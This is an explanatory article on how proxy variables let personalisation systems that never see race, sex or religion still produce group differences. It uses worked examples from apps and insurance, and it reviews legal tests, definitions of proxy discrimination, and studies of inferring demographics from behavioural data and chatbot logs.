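# Proxy variables in algorithmic personalisation: how traits and behaviour can stand in for protected characteristics

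## What proxy variables are and how personalisation uses them

Personalisation means using data about a person to decide what to show, offer, charge or ask them. For example, a shop's website may reorder products based on a customer's past purchases, and a car insurer may set prices based on how people drive. Many legal systems restrict unequal treatment on grounds such as race, sex, age, disability or religion, which are known as protected characteristics. Companies that personalise often keep these attributes out of their systems. Researchers call a system that receives none of them "group-blind", and call this approach "fairness through unawareness".

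Leaving a protected characteristic out of the data often removes only some of the information about it, because other data carry the same information. Anyone who knows a person's first name can usually guess their sex, and in a segregated city an address is a reasonably good clue to ethnicity. A proxy variable is a signal of this kind, which can stand in for a protected characteristic in a decision. A company can rely on one without intending to or noticing.

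### One system, from data to action

A company that sells a language-learning app might have money for a limited number of half-price subscriptions and want to give them to people who will keep learning.

The app starts by collecting two kinds of signals. New users fill in a short questionnaire about how organised they are and whether they feel sharper in the morning or late at night. Their answers are trait signals, which measure fairly stable characteristics such as personality or chronotype (the tendency to be active and to sleep earlier or later in the day). The app then logs when each lesson starts, how long the user takes to answer and how soon they open a reminder. These logs are behavioural signals, which record what a person does. Inferring traits from logs is easier than asking users to fill in questionnaires, but it can be wrong, because a lesson at one in the morning could come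 from a night owl, a nurse on her break or a father whose baby has woken up.

Next the company computes a score. Its engineers take the records of past subscribers, label each one "stayed" or "left", and run a machine-learning program that finds which signals went with staying. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, explains the method with a spam filter. People label old e-mails as spam or not spam, and the computer finds which features, such as certain phrases or sender addresses, go with each label. For the app, the output might be a probability of 0.72 that a new user will still be active in three months. Some companies sort people into segments instead, and would put the same user in one such as "steady evening learner".

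Then the company chooses an intervention. It might show the half-price offer to everyone who scores above 0.6, and send everyone a reminder at 8 p.m. because past users responded most often at that hour. The prediction doesn't determine either choice. With a bigger budget, the company could lower the cut-off to 0.4, and it could ask people when they want their reminder.

Finally, the app records who took the offer, who opened the reminder and who stayed, and the engineers use those records to update the model. Small differences can grow as this repeats. A waiter who works evenings ignores the eight o'clock reminder, his score drops, and he sees fewer offers. He can't accept an offer he never saw, so there is no record that he would have. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a similar loop in policing. Officers who pay extra attention to a neighbourhood with average crime levels will register more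 crime there than elsewhere, and predictions based on those records can amplify the imbalance.

At no point did the app hold a field for sex, race or religion.

### Two meanings of "proxy"

The word "proxy" causes a good deal of confusion in this subject, because people use it for two different things.

A proxy variable is a signal that stands in for group membership. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a computer science paper, uses "proxy" in this sense, for a feature that correlates with a protected class and whose use can result in indirect discrimination. The paper notes that statisticians and some American lawyers instead use the word for a stand-in for a quality that is hard to observe.

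People use stand-ins for hard-to-observe qualities whenever they have to tell a computer what to predict. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, explained the difficulty to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law. An employer wants "good" employees, but a computer can only search for something specific and measurable, so someone has to choose a definition, such as high sales or never being late. Reasonable people will disagree about which to use, and some definitions can disadvantage protected groups more than others. The language app has the same problem, because its customers want to speak Spanish, but the company can more easily count whether they are still active in three months.

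The quantity that a model predicts is usually called the target, or target variable, and using that word for it avoids most of the confusion with proxy variables. A bad target and a proxy variable also need different fixes. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort its applications, based on admission files from earlier years. The program's target was therefore the applicants whom staff used to admit, rather than those who would make good doctors. It discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, apparently because the staff had done so. Removing a proxy variable from the program would have left the target just as skewed.

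A single requirement can be a proxy in both senses. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, an early American discrimination case that *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* cites, the company required a high-school diploma, which it said was a sign of future competence in better jobs. The diploma was a poor proxy for that competence. It also disproportionately excluded Black employees, which made it a proxy for race.

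### Two routes to unequal results

A system that ignores group membership can still produce unequal results because groups differ on the signal it uses. Barocas and Selbst give the example of Evolv, a company whose software estimated which employees would soon quit. Evolv found that one of the best predictors was the distance between a worker's home and workplace. American cities are segregated by race and ethnicity, so this distance can correlate strongly with both. The distance is measured accurately, and the software would treat two people who live equally far away in the same way, but the distances differ between groups. Evolv saw the problem and dropped the factor, though other companies went on using it for the same purpose.

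Inequality can also arise because circumstances stop some people from showing the behaviour that the system rewards. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines an employer that defines a good worker as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further out, where traffic jams and unreliable trains make them late more often, they will score badly even if they outperform their colleagues at everything else. Often the obstacle is a schedule constraint, a limit that work, care or religious duties set on when a person can act. If the language app gives a bonus for practising seven days in a row, an observant Jewish user who stays off her phone on the Sabbath will never earn it, so her record will be a poor measure of her commitment even though it logs her lessons accurately.

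Living far from work appears in both examples, as a signal in the Evolv case and as a cause of lateness in the other. The two routes will often occur together in real data, but they need different remedies. The app could award the bonus for six days out of seven with almost no loss to itself, and the observant user would then qualify. No such adjustment is available where the groups really do differ on something the company has good reason to measure.

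### When a difference is a wrong

The simplest measure of unequal results is the selection-rate ratio, which is one group's rate of receiving a benefit divided by the rate of the most favoured group. If 30% of men and 21% of women see the half-price offer, the ratio is 0.7. For employment, American regulators use the four-fifths rule of thumb. A selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group below 80% of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024).

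The rule's future is in doubt. Maurer (2026) reported in August, in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'*, that the EEOC has proposed rescinding the guidelines that employers have used for some 50 years to check their selection procedures. By then, the Justice Department had issued an opinion that the agency's approach to unequal outcomes is unconstitutional because it pressured employers into racial discrimination. Experts told Maurer that employers should keep analysing adverse impact anyway. Anyone can still calculate the ratio even if the rule is withdrawn.

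A low ratio shows that a difference exists, but not whether anyone has done wrong. In British and European law, indirect discrimination means an unjustified disadvantage to a protected group from a neutral rule; the nearest American concept is disparate impact. A van-hire firm that asks for a driving licence turns away every blind customer, but hardly anyone would call this unjustified, because the licence is plainly relevant to driving a van. Most signals in personalisation are much less clear-cut. Barocas and Selbst concede that there is no obvious way to decide how strongly a relevant signal must correlate with group membership before it becomes worrying, or how relevant it must be to justify its use despite the correlation. They describe proxy effects as a problem of models that are "too good", because the model accurately detects a quality that the employer wants but that is unevenly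 distributed in an unequal society. These cases are harder to resolve than those involving faulty models, which everyone agrees should be fixed.

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, define the term more precisely. They count a neutral practice that harms a protected group as proxy discrimination only if the practice is useful at least partly because it harms that group. Their example is a life insurer whose pricing model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. People often join such a group because the cancers run in their family. If the insurer could add each applicant's genetic risk to the model, group membership would probably stop predicting claims, because it had been standing in for that risk.

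In the same example, Black applicants may well pay more on average, but the authors would call this disparate impact, not proxy discrimination by race, because membership would predict claims just as well if the insurer added race to the model. This conclusion depends on their explicit assumption that variables such as income or access to healthcare can explain any racial differences in life expectancy.

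The test is attractive because it replaces an argument about motives with the statistical question of whether the signal keeps its predictive power once the model includes the protected characteristic. In practice, this requires data on that characteristic, which a group-blind company doesn't have. The test is also narrow. Someone concerned mainly with who pays more may not be much reassured to learn that the higher price was, in the paper's word, "fortuitous".

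### From redlining to data mining

Redlining is the model case of a proxy, and it is much older than machine learning. Federal Reserve History's *Redlining* defines it as denying people credit because of where they live, even if they personally qualify for a loan. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which insured American mortgages, did this from 1934, its first year of operation. Its staff reasoned that no loan was sound in a neighbourhood where Black people lived or might move in, because property values could fall over the life of the loan. Congress outlawed racially motivated redlining in the Fair Housing Act of 1968.

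Popular accounts usually blame a different agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), whose surviving maps mark Black neighbourhoods in red. The Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022) reports on a study of more than 16,000 loans in three cities that points to the FHA instead. The HOLC had made 90% of its loans before it began mapping, and Black borrowers' share of those loans roughly matched their share of homeowners. In Baltimore, the FHA insured loans for 25 Black households between 1935 and 1940, while the HOLC made hundreds of loans to Black borrowers. *Searching for the Origins of Redlining of Black Neighborhoods*, a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, adds that private lenders did not get the maps from the HOLC.

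Prince and Schwarcz treat redlining as the standard example of intentional proxy discrimination, in which firms covertly used geography to discriminate. A lender that refuses certain postcodes and never mentions race is acting covertly in this sense. The FHA was less covert, since it wrote openly of "inharmonious racial groups" in its 1938 underwriting manual. In both cases, address stood in for race, and applicants who could have repaid a loan went without one.

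Data mining, the automated search for patterns in large datasets, can exclude people without anyone deciding where to draw the line. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) made this argument in the form that most later work takes up. An algorithm is only as good as its data, and the data may reflect the prejudices of earlier decision-makers or the biases of society at large. Data mining can also find useful patterns that result from past exclusion. The resulting discrimination is almost always unintentional, which makes it hard to trace and hard to explain to a court. In their testimony, Barocas and Selbst granted that an employer could deliberately use data mining to find obscure proxies. They thought this the lesser worry, because employment discrimination is already so difficult to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from such an expensive way of hiding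 it.

Prince and Schwarcz think that deleting the postcode along with the race field usually works for human decision-makers, whose accidental proxies tend to be obvious. They expect it to fail for machine learning whenever the protected characteristic helps to predict the target in a way that no permitted data capture more directly. Without the intuitive proxies, the program will find less intuitive ones, because it searches for whatever correlates with the target. This argument rests on how prediction works and covers only characteristics that carry such information. If income explains all of a difference between groups and the model has income data, a stand-in for the group adds nothing to the prediction. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, reaches a similar conclusion about hiding protected categories and points out that it creates a conflict for the law.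 A decision-maker must ignore the protected characteristic to avoid treating people differently by group, but must take it into account to avoid unequal results.

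## How a rule that ignores group membership still produces group differences

*AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of research on fairness with missing demographic data, concludes that deleting the race or sex field is generally not enough to make a system fair. Small worked examples show why, and also show that people use the phrase "proxy discrimination" for mechanisms that have little in common.

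### Many weak signals make one strong one

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and a yes/no signal, such as whether someone has visited a particular website, is present in 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Guessing "A" whenever the signal is present and "B" whenever it is absent will be right 60% of the time, which isn't much better than tossing a coin.

Now take 25 such signals. Assume that within each group they are independent, so that one signal tells you nothing about the others. Count how many each person shows and guess "A" for anyone with 13 or more. Members of group A show 15 on average and members of group B show 10. Individual counts vary, but the accidents that push single signals up or down partly cancel in the total, so most people end up on their own group's side of the line. The chance of a correct guess is the chance that a member of group A shows at least 13:

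P(correct) = Σ C(25, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(25−k), summed over k from 13 to 25, ≈ 0.85

With 101 signals, the guess would be right about 98% of the time. The gap between the groups' average counts grows in proportion to the number of signals, while the random spread grows only with the square root of that number. Weaker signals therefore work too, if there are enough of them. About a hundred signals that split the groups 55% to 45% do as well as 25 that split them 60% to 40%.

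Redundant encoding is the presence of a protected characteristic in other data, often spread over many signals that are each weakly related to it. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) described it in *Fairness Through Awareness*, partly in response to cases of personalisation. In one case, according to the *Wall Street Journal*, a tracking network sorted website visitors into 66 groups by their browsing, location and shopping. The bank Capital One used those groups to decide which credit card to show each visitor. When such decisions rest on months or years of online activity, they write, membership of a demographic group may be "embedded holographically in the history". For example, deleting the fields for sex and sexual interest from a gay man's Facebook data almost surely doesn't hide his sexuality. They add that the encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody recognises it.

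A rule can produce large group differences without inferring anyone's group if it adds up many signals that each differ slightly between groups. Suppose the language app from the previous section treats each of the 25 signals as a mild sign of commitment and gives its discount to everyone who shows at least 13. About 85% of group A and 15% of group B would get it, a selection-rate ratio of 0.18. A rule that used just one of the signals would give the discount to 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 0.67.

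Real signals are rarely independent. Someone who opens the app at one in the morning will often also order food late and charge her phone at noon, and all three records partly capture the same late habits. Once you have the first, the others say little about her group that you didn't already know. In the extreme case, 25 copies of the same signal leave you right 60% of the time. In between, if every pair of signals has a correlation of ρ within each group, then n signals are worth roughly

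n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, the 25 signals are worth about 4.3, and the guess is right about two-thirds of the time. Collecting thousands more of the same kind would barely help, because their worth can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 5. A different kind of clue, such as a first name, would do much more.

Some related signals reveal more about group membership together than separately. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) gives the example of the language someone speaks at home, which is a much better indicator of whether they are an immigrant once you know which country the home is in. An engineer who checks fields one at a time will miss combinations like this.

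A system with rich data does not necessarily discriminate. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* notes that, given enough inputs, one can expect to predict any protected class from them, so a ban on inputs that jointly reveal group membership would rule out most machine learning. Prince and Schwarcz argued that whether a model uses that information depends on how much group membership helps to predict the target. For simple models, there is a formula for the effect.

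### Leaving the group out changes the other weights

A linear regression predicts an outcome by multiplying each signal by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose that an outcome y really does follow the equation

y = bx + cg

where x is a signal, g is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and b and c are the weights. An engineer removes g and fits the model on x alone. If x and g are related, part of g can be rewritten in terms of x:

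g = a + dx + r

Here d is the slope of g on x, meaning how much the group's share rises when x rises by one. The constant a makes the averages come out right, and r is the remainder, which is uncorrelated with x. Putting the second equation into the first gives

y = ca + (b + cd)x + cr

So the weight on x changes from b to b + cd. With b = 2, c = 3 and d = 0.5, it becomes 2 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.5. Statisticians call the extra 1.5 omitted-variable bias. It disappears if c is zero, because the group then makes no difference beyond x, or if d is zero, because x is then uncorrelated with group membership. If c and d have opposite signs, the weight falls below b. With c = −3, for example, it would be 0.5.

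The extra 1.5 is easier to judge as money. Suppose a car insurer's customers are half men and half women. Let y be a driver's expected claims above a base amount, in hundreds of pounds, x be 1 for a powerful car, and g be 1 for a man. Half the cars are powerful, and men drive 75% of those and 25% of the rest, so d is 0.5. The insurer leaves sex out of its model and charges what the model predicts.

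| Driver | Expected claims above base | Price above base | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, ordinary car | £0 | £75 | +£75 |
| Woman, powerful car | £200 | £425 | +£225 |
| Man, ordinary car | £300 | £75 | −£225 |
| Man, powerful car | £500 | £425 | −£75 |

A powerful car adds £200 to anyone's expected claims, but the insurer charges £350 for it. The extra £150 is in effect a charge for probably being a man, and the woman with the powerful car pays it too. She overpays by another £75 because the model spreads part of the men's extra cost over everyone. The man with the ordinary car underpays by the same total, £225, because his data look like a woman's. The largest errors fall on the people who are least typical of their group.

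On average, however, men pay £175 more than women. If the insurer charged only the £200 that the car itself accounts for, the gap would be £100, and if it used sex openly, the gap would be £400. Deleting the sex field has more than halved the gap between men and women, but it is still larger than their cars explain.

Richer data would change who has grounds for complaint. With enough additional signals, the model could largely infer each driver's sex and recover most of the £300 difference between otherwise similar men and women. The woman with the powerful car would then get roughly the right price, and men would pay about what they would have paid if the form had asked for their sex. The insurer would judge people who are unusual for their group more accurately than it does with thin data, but in practice it would be using the characteristic it claims to ignore.

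The formula holds exactly for ordinary linear regression and is only a guide for more complicated models. Applied in reverse, it quantifies the test that Prince and Schwarcz propose. An auditor who adds sex to the insurer's model will see the weight on a powerful car fall from 3.5 to 2. Some proposed corrections rely on the same comparison. Tschantz traces this view of proxies back at least to a report by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, and warns that some methods will mislead the auditor. Ridge regression, which discourages large weights, splits the weight equally between two signals that carry the same information. An auditor could then conclude that either signal is a proxy for the other, depending on which one she started with.

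### When only some people can answer

In the insurance example, the groups differed in both their cars and their claims. Unequal results can also arise when groups don't differ in the quality the company is looking for.

Suppose a health app offers free coaching to users who answer a prompt at 8 p.m., reasonably assuming that people who answer are motivated. In both group A and group B, 60% of people are motivated. Only motivated people answer, and they always do when they are free. However, 10% of group A and 30% of group B work in the evening and cannot answer. In each group, evening workers are as likely to be motivated as everyone else.

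In group A, 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of people answer and qualify, compared with 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% in group B. The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.78, slightly below the 0.8 that American regulators use as a warning sign in employment. The level of motivation doesn't affect this ratio because it is the same in both groups and cancels out, leaving 0.7 / 0.9.

The app could instead prompt people during their own free hours. Every motivated person could then answer, so 60% of each group would qualify and the ratio would be 1. The company would need to find out when people are free, but not their race, sex or religion. Finding out their free hours takes some effort, but keeping the prompt open until the following evening would work about as well for anyone with a spare moment during the day.

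Not answering a prompt is a different signal of motivation in each group, but a group-blind system cannot use that difference. Out of every 100 people in group B, 58 don't answer, and 18 of those are motivated people at work. In group A, 46 don't answer, and only 6 of those are motivated. A person who doesn't answer therefore has a 31% chance of being motivated in group B and a 13% chance in group A. A system that treats all non-responders alike will estimate 23% for both groups, which is too low for B and too high for A.

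Giving the app everyone's group would correct that, but only crudely. Giving it their shift patterns would work far better, because 60% of the silent people who were at work are motivated, while none of the silent people who were free are. Someone who sees a ratio of 0.78 and looks for a hidden stand-in for race could easily overlook that the app is missing people's schedules.

### When the system learns from silence

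So far the app has asked once. If it keeps asking and adjusting, it can get into the same loop as the language app did with its waiter, and a temporary obstacle can become lasting.

Suppose the app estimates how likely each user is to respond and updates that estimate after every prompt. A new user starts at 60%, as if she had already answered six prompts out of ten. To avoid pestering people, the app stops prompting anyone whose estimate falls below 30%. A cook who works evenings misses her first eleven prompts, so her estimate drops to 6/21, or 29%, and the app stops prompting her.

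The app has correctly learned that a prompt at eight o'clock doesn't help the cook, but it has stored this as a fact about her rather than about the hour. In the spring she moves to the day shift and could answer every evening, but her score stays at 29% because the app no longer sends her prompts.

A more careful system might estimate benefit instead of response by comparing how much people's health habits improve with and without prompts. For evening workers, it would find no benefit. This would be accurate for prompts sent at 8 p.m., but a manager who reads "no benefit" could easily spend the coaching budget on other people.

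Companies seldom have enough data on one person to learn much, so they pool similar users, and the harm then reaches other people in the pool. Suppose the app groups people who use their phones after midnight into one segment. This segment includes all the evening workers, as well as the night owls, who make up another 10% of each group and are free at eight. It contains 20% of group A and 40% of group B. Two-thirds of its members are at work when the prompt arrives, so only 20% of the segment responds, compared with 60% of other users. If the app drops segments that respond less than 40% of the time, 48% of group A and 36% of group B will receive coaching.

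The ratio has slipped from 0.78 to 0.75, and both groups are six percentage points worse off. The newly excluded are night owls who would have answered, but who lose their coaching because their habits resemble those of people on a late shift. Late-night phone use has become a proxy for working hours and, less directly, for group membership.

Dwork and colleagues include a related problem, the "self-fulfilling prophecy", in their catalogue of discriminatory practices. A malicious company deliberately picks unsuitable members of a group so that the group builds up a bad track record. A careless company gets a similar result by picking members at random instead of choosing qualified ones. The evening prompt can cause a related problem because its hour was badly chosen, even without malice or carelessness about whom to pick.

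To break the feedback loop, the app has to collect data that its own rule would not have produced. It could occasionally prompt people it would otherwise skip, but this will only help if it also varies the hour. An evening worker who gets a few more prompts at eight will ignore those too and confirm her low score. The engineers could also record "was not available" separately from "was not interested", if they can tell the two apart.

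### What counts as proxy discrimination

Response logs often don't show whether a gap between groups comes from when people are free or how motivated they are. Suppose that in a second town everybody is free at eight, but 54% of group A and 42% of group B are motivated. The logs from the two towns would look the same, but moving the prompt would close the gap only in the first.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, construct two causal structures that generate exactly the same data, but they would call only one of the structures discriminatory. A test based only on statistical patterns therefore cannot distinguish them. This is the main reason for defining proxy discrimination in terms of causes.

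Their approach starts with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. For the health app, an arrow might run from group membership to evening work, from evening work to answering the prompt, and from the answer to coaching. Another runs from motivation to the answer. A proxy, in their definition, is any variable downstream of the protected characteristic that "we choose to label as a proxy". They have in mind something observable that correlates with the characteristic and that, in our view, should not affect the prediction. A prediction R is free of proxy discrimination based on a proxy P if

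P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′

"Do" means setting the proxy to a value, as in an experiment, rather than observing people who already have that value. Kilbertus and colleagues intervene on proxies because it is hard to say what changing someone's race or sex would mean, whereas changing a name on an application or the hours of a shift is straightforward.

If evening work is labelled as the proxy, the prompt fails the test, because nobody would get coaching if everyone worked evenings, but 60% would if nobody did. Prompts sent during people's own free hours pass, because 60% qualify in both cases. These results match most people's intuition about the case.

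The verdict depends on how we classify the variable, though. Kilbertus and colleagues also allow for "resolving variables", which the protected characteristic influences in a way that we accept as non-discriminatory. In their example, women had a lower overall acceptance rate at Berkeley because they applied to more competitive departments. Anyone who considers the choice of department a matter for the applicant will treat it as resolving. Someone could say the same of evening jobs, and the health app would then not count as discriminatory. We cannot determine mathematically whether a person who waits tables at night chose the job freely or took the only work available.

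Under this definition, a model may need to receive a proxy to avoid proxy discrimination if the proxy influences the other inputs. Suppose that working evenings lowers the number of prompts a person answers each month by ten. An app that knows who works evenings can add the ten back, but an app without this information has only the distorted count. In the all-or-nothing example, even knowing who works evenings wouldn't help much, because evening workers never answer and the app can't infer their motivation from their silence. The app could satisfy the equation, which requires only equal chances, by giving coaching to a random 60% of evening workers, but many of those places would go to people who don't want them.

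Both of these causal tests need a valid causal graph, as *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) points out, and people will often disagree about where the arrows go. Tschantz also objects that a good proxy need not be an effect of what it stands in for. An employer who wants to avoid workers with high medical bills could favour applicants who are willing to collect shopping trolleys. Good health contributes to both this willingness and low medical bills, but neither causes the other. Similarly, if people belong to group B and work evenings because of where they grew up, evening work isn't an effect of group membership, and the definition doesn't apply.

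### Looking inside the program

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* examines a program's own calculations and doesn't use a causal graph of the world. It defines "proxy use" as a step in the calculation whose result is strongly associated with the protected class and has a causal influence on the output. The association has to run in both directions. Tschantz illustrates this with a gym that has separate changing rooms for men and women. A locker number reveals a person's sex but can't be worked out from it, so the number is not a proxy by this definition. If a program uses the number to work out which changing room someone was in, the result of that step is a proxy.

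The paper measures the strength of the association between a step's result X and the protected class Z as

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains when you know Z, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about X and Z together. The measure is 0 if X and Z are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

For the majority vote over 25 signals, d is about 0.24, while for one of those signals alone it is about 0.015. For answering the 8 p.m. prompt, it is about 0.005. The answer strongly influences the decision, since replacing it with a randomly chosen user's answer would change the decision about half the time, but it is barely associated with the group. An analyst would have to set the threshold below 0.005 to catch it, and at that level almost any habit that differs slightly between groups would count as a proxy. So a definition that works well for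 redundant encoding misses the evening prompt almost entirely, even though the prompt produces a ratio that an employer would notice.

A rule can also use a proxy for group membership without producing group differences. The paper describes a bank that lends to people in white postcodes and disguises this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably decline. Race and loan offers are then unrelated, and the selection-rate ratio shows no disparity. This still counts as proxy use because the program sorts postcodes by race, but an auditor has to be able to read the code to find it. The paper proves that no definition of proxy use based only on a program's inputs and outputs can meet four modest conditions at once. One of these conditions is that replacing race with a perfect predictor of race should not change the verdict.

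*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) uses an even stricter definition, under which one variable is a proxy for another if, in some context, knowing the first lets you infer the second with certainty. The German credit data used in the paper include no single women who want a loan to buy a car. A decision based partly on an applicant being single and wanting a car loan therefore applies only to men, even if it never mentions sex. The evening prompt creates no such certainty, because both groups contain people who answer and people who don't. One applicant who broke the pattern would undo the inference in the credit data too, so the definition is rather fragile for large populations.

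Tschantz compares several of the earlier definitions and concludes that no single one is correct. He breaks the idea down into a set of relationships, and thinks the phrase "proxy discrimination" becomes more apt as more of them hold and as they get stronger. By that standard the evening prompt is a middling case. The app uses the answers, it doesn't use group membership, the results differ between groups, and the use of the answers causes the difference. But the answers are a very weak guide to anyone's group, and the app uses them because they show motivation. It would go on doing so if it had everyone's group on file. Prince and Schwarcz apply a narrower test, which is whether a signal is useful because of its link to the group, so they would call the evening prompt disparate impact and keep the term "proxy discrimination" for cases such as the £150 in the insurance example.

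Part of this disagreement is about words. Tschantz doubts that it is worth trying to define and eliminate proxy discrimination as such, because he argues that any definition will either be artificially narrow or forbid almost all classification. But the choice of definition also determines which cases people get to judge. Under the scheme of Kilbertus and colleagues, people decide at the start which variables should not matter, so anyone who thinks that people shouldn't miss out on coaching because they work a late shift can put that into the analysis. *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* also leaves the final decision to human judgement, but people review only the uses that have passed the association threshold, so they would never see the evening prompt.

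## How much traits and behaviour reveal about group membership

The worked examples used invented signal strengths. To measure how much real data reveal, researchers take people whose sex, age or ethnicity they know, hide those facts from a computer program, and test how well it can guess them from the rest of the data. They have done this with web pages, Facebook likes, adverts and, most recently, chatbot logs.

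An accuracy score such as 80% means little on its own, because in a sample with 82% men, a program that always guesses "man" is right 82% of the time. Many studies therefore report an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. For each group, it combines the share of the program's guesses for that group that are right with the share of the group's members that the program finds. A macro F1 counts all groups equally, while a weighted F1 counts larger groups more.

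### Web pages and likes

*Demographic Prediction Based on User's Browsing Behavior* (Hu, Zeng and colleagues, 2007) used one week of clicks by 189,480 users of a large website to predict their sex and age. A program learned which pages attracted each sex and age group, then treated every page a new user had clicked as a separate clue. This gave a macro F1 of 0.70 for sex and 0.46 for five age groups. Most users had clicked fewer than 30 pages, so the researchers filled the gaps with information from people who had similar histories, which raised the scores to 0.80 and 0.60. Many of the clues were easy to guess, such as baby and food pages for women and car pages for men. Age was harder to predict, and the program recognised fewer than half of the teenagers.

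Hu and colleagues also describe earlier work in which a program used bloggers' writing style to guess their sex correctly 80% of the time and their age group 76% of the time. The three age groups were 13–17, 23–27 and 33–42, with wide gaps between them, so the program never had to tell a 22-year-old from a 23-year-old.

The best-known study in this field, *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), used the Facebook likes of more than 58,000 volunteers. Its model distinguished Black from white Americans in 95% of cases, gay from straight men in 88%, and Democrats from Republicans in 85%.

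These percentages are easy to misread because they are AUC values. An AUC is the chance that a model scores a random member of one group higher than a random member of the other, so guessing would get 50%. Suppose that one man in twenty is gay and that a model with an AUC of 88% uses a cut-off that classifies about 80% of each group correctly, which is roughly what bell-shaped scores would allow. About five out of six men it labels gay would be straight, because straight men far outnumber gay men. An advertiser may still find this error rate acceptable, although the men who are labelled may object to it.

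In *Coming Apart?* (2018), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Emir Kamenica measured the cultural distance between groups of Americans by how accurately a program could guess a person's income, education, sex, race or politics from their media habits, purchases, use of time or attitudes. For most of the groups and habits they compared, this distance had stayed broadly constant for decades. So proxies of this kind probably don't depend on one website or one generation's tastes.

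### Asking a language model

The earlier programs had to learn from data on thousands of people whose characteristics were already known. Now anyone can paste a person's records into a language model and ask it to infer that person's characteristics.

In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models could infer personal traits from 435,314 adverts that Facebook had shown to 891 Australians. Using only descriptions of the adverts, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash guessed sex correctly for 75% of the users and put 41% in the right one of seven age brackets, missing by less than one bracket on average. From a single browsing session it got sex right only 59% of the time, so most of the information came from combining adverts across sessions. About 64% of the sample belonged to one sex, so the 75% is only about 11 percentage points better than guessing that sex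 every time. Six human volunteers judged 100 of the sessions and averaged 74% for sex. GPT-5 got 76% on the same sessions, so a newer model could do about as well as a person from very little data.

Chatbot conversations contain much more of a person's own words. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated facts about themselves, such as their age or sex, and asked an open model, Llama 3.3, to guess three characteristics.

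| Characteristic | Always guessing the largest group | Conventional program | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Sex | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket (four) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

*Scores are weighted F1.*

The score for country is the least surprising, since Brazilians mostly write in Portuguese. Some place names may also have stayed in the messages, because the researchers describe their use of software that detects place names as part of a separate audit. When the model could identify a user's sex reliably, it typically reached the right answer within the first 5% of the messages.

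The model recognised 89% of the men but only half of the women, and it didn't correctly identify any user aged 45 or over. When it explained its guesses, it often took technical questions as a sign that a user was male and modern interests as a sign that a user was young. These explanations may not be the real reasons for its guesses, but they fit its errors. If a company used these guesses, a female programmer would tend to get what the company intended for men. As in the insurance example, the errors mostly affect people who are unusual for their group.

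For 212 of the Indian users, Zaman and Garimella could compare ChatGPT logs with search and video histories. Google searches predicted sex best, with a weighted F1 of 0.90, but 82% of these users were men, so always guessing "man" would have scored 0.74. YouTube searches predicted religion best, at 0.83, while ChatGPT logs scored 0.71. If the sample had the same religious mix as India, where about 80% of people are Hindu, always guessing "Hindu" would also have scored about 0.71.

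Some studies that seem to infer group membership from behaviour may rely mostly on names. *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* (2025) reports that GPT models given only the names from 263 profiles on X achieved 94% accuracy for sex, 69% for race or ethnicity and 35% for age group. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) found that models guessed sex equally well for suspended and active accounts, which suggests that they relied mainly on the account names. A company that deletes names would lose much of this accuracy but keep whatever the posts reveal.

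### Résumés with built-in cues

The highest scores come from studies in which researchers wrote the cues themselves. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues made 40 versions of each of 100 artificial résumés for jobs in Singapore. The versions had no names and differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies, which the researchers chose to match stereotypes of four ethnic groups and two sexes. Language models inferred ethnicity with a macro F1 of at least 0.925 and sex with a macro F1 of at least 0.911.

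The researchers also removed the cues one kind at a time to see which mattered. For Gemini 3 Flash, languages alone were enough for ethnicity. Without any of the cues, its score fell from 0.97 to 0.13. Sex depended on several weaker cues:

| Cues in the résumé | Macro F1 for sex |
|---|---|
| Languages only | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | 0.86 |
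| All four kinds | 0.98 |

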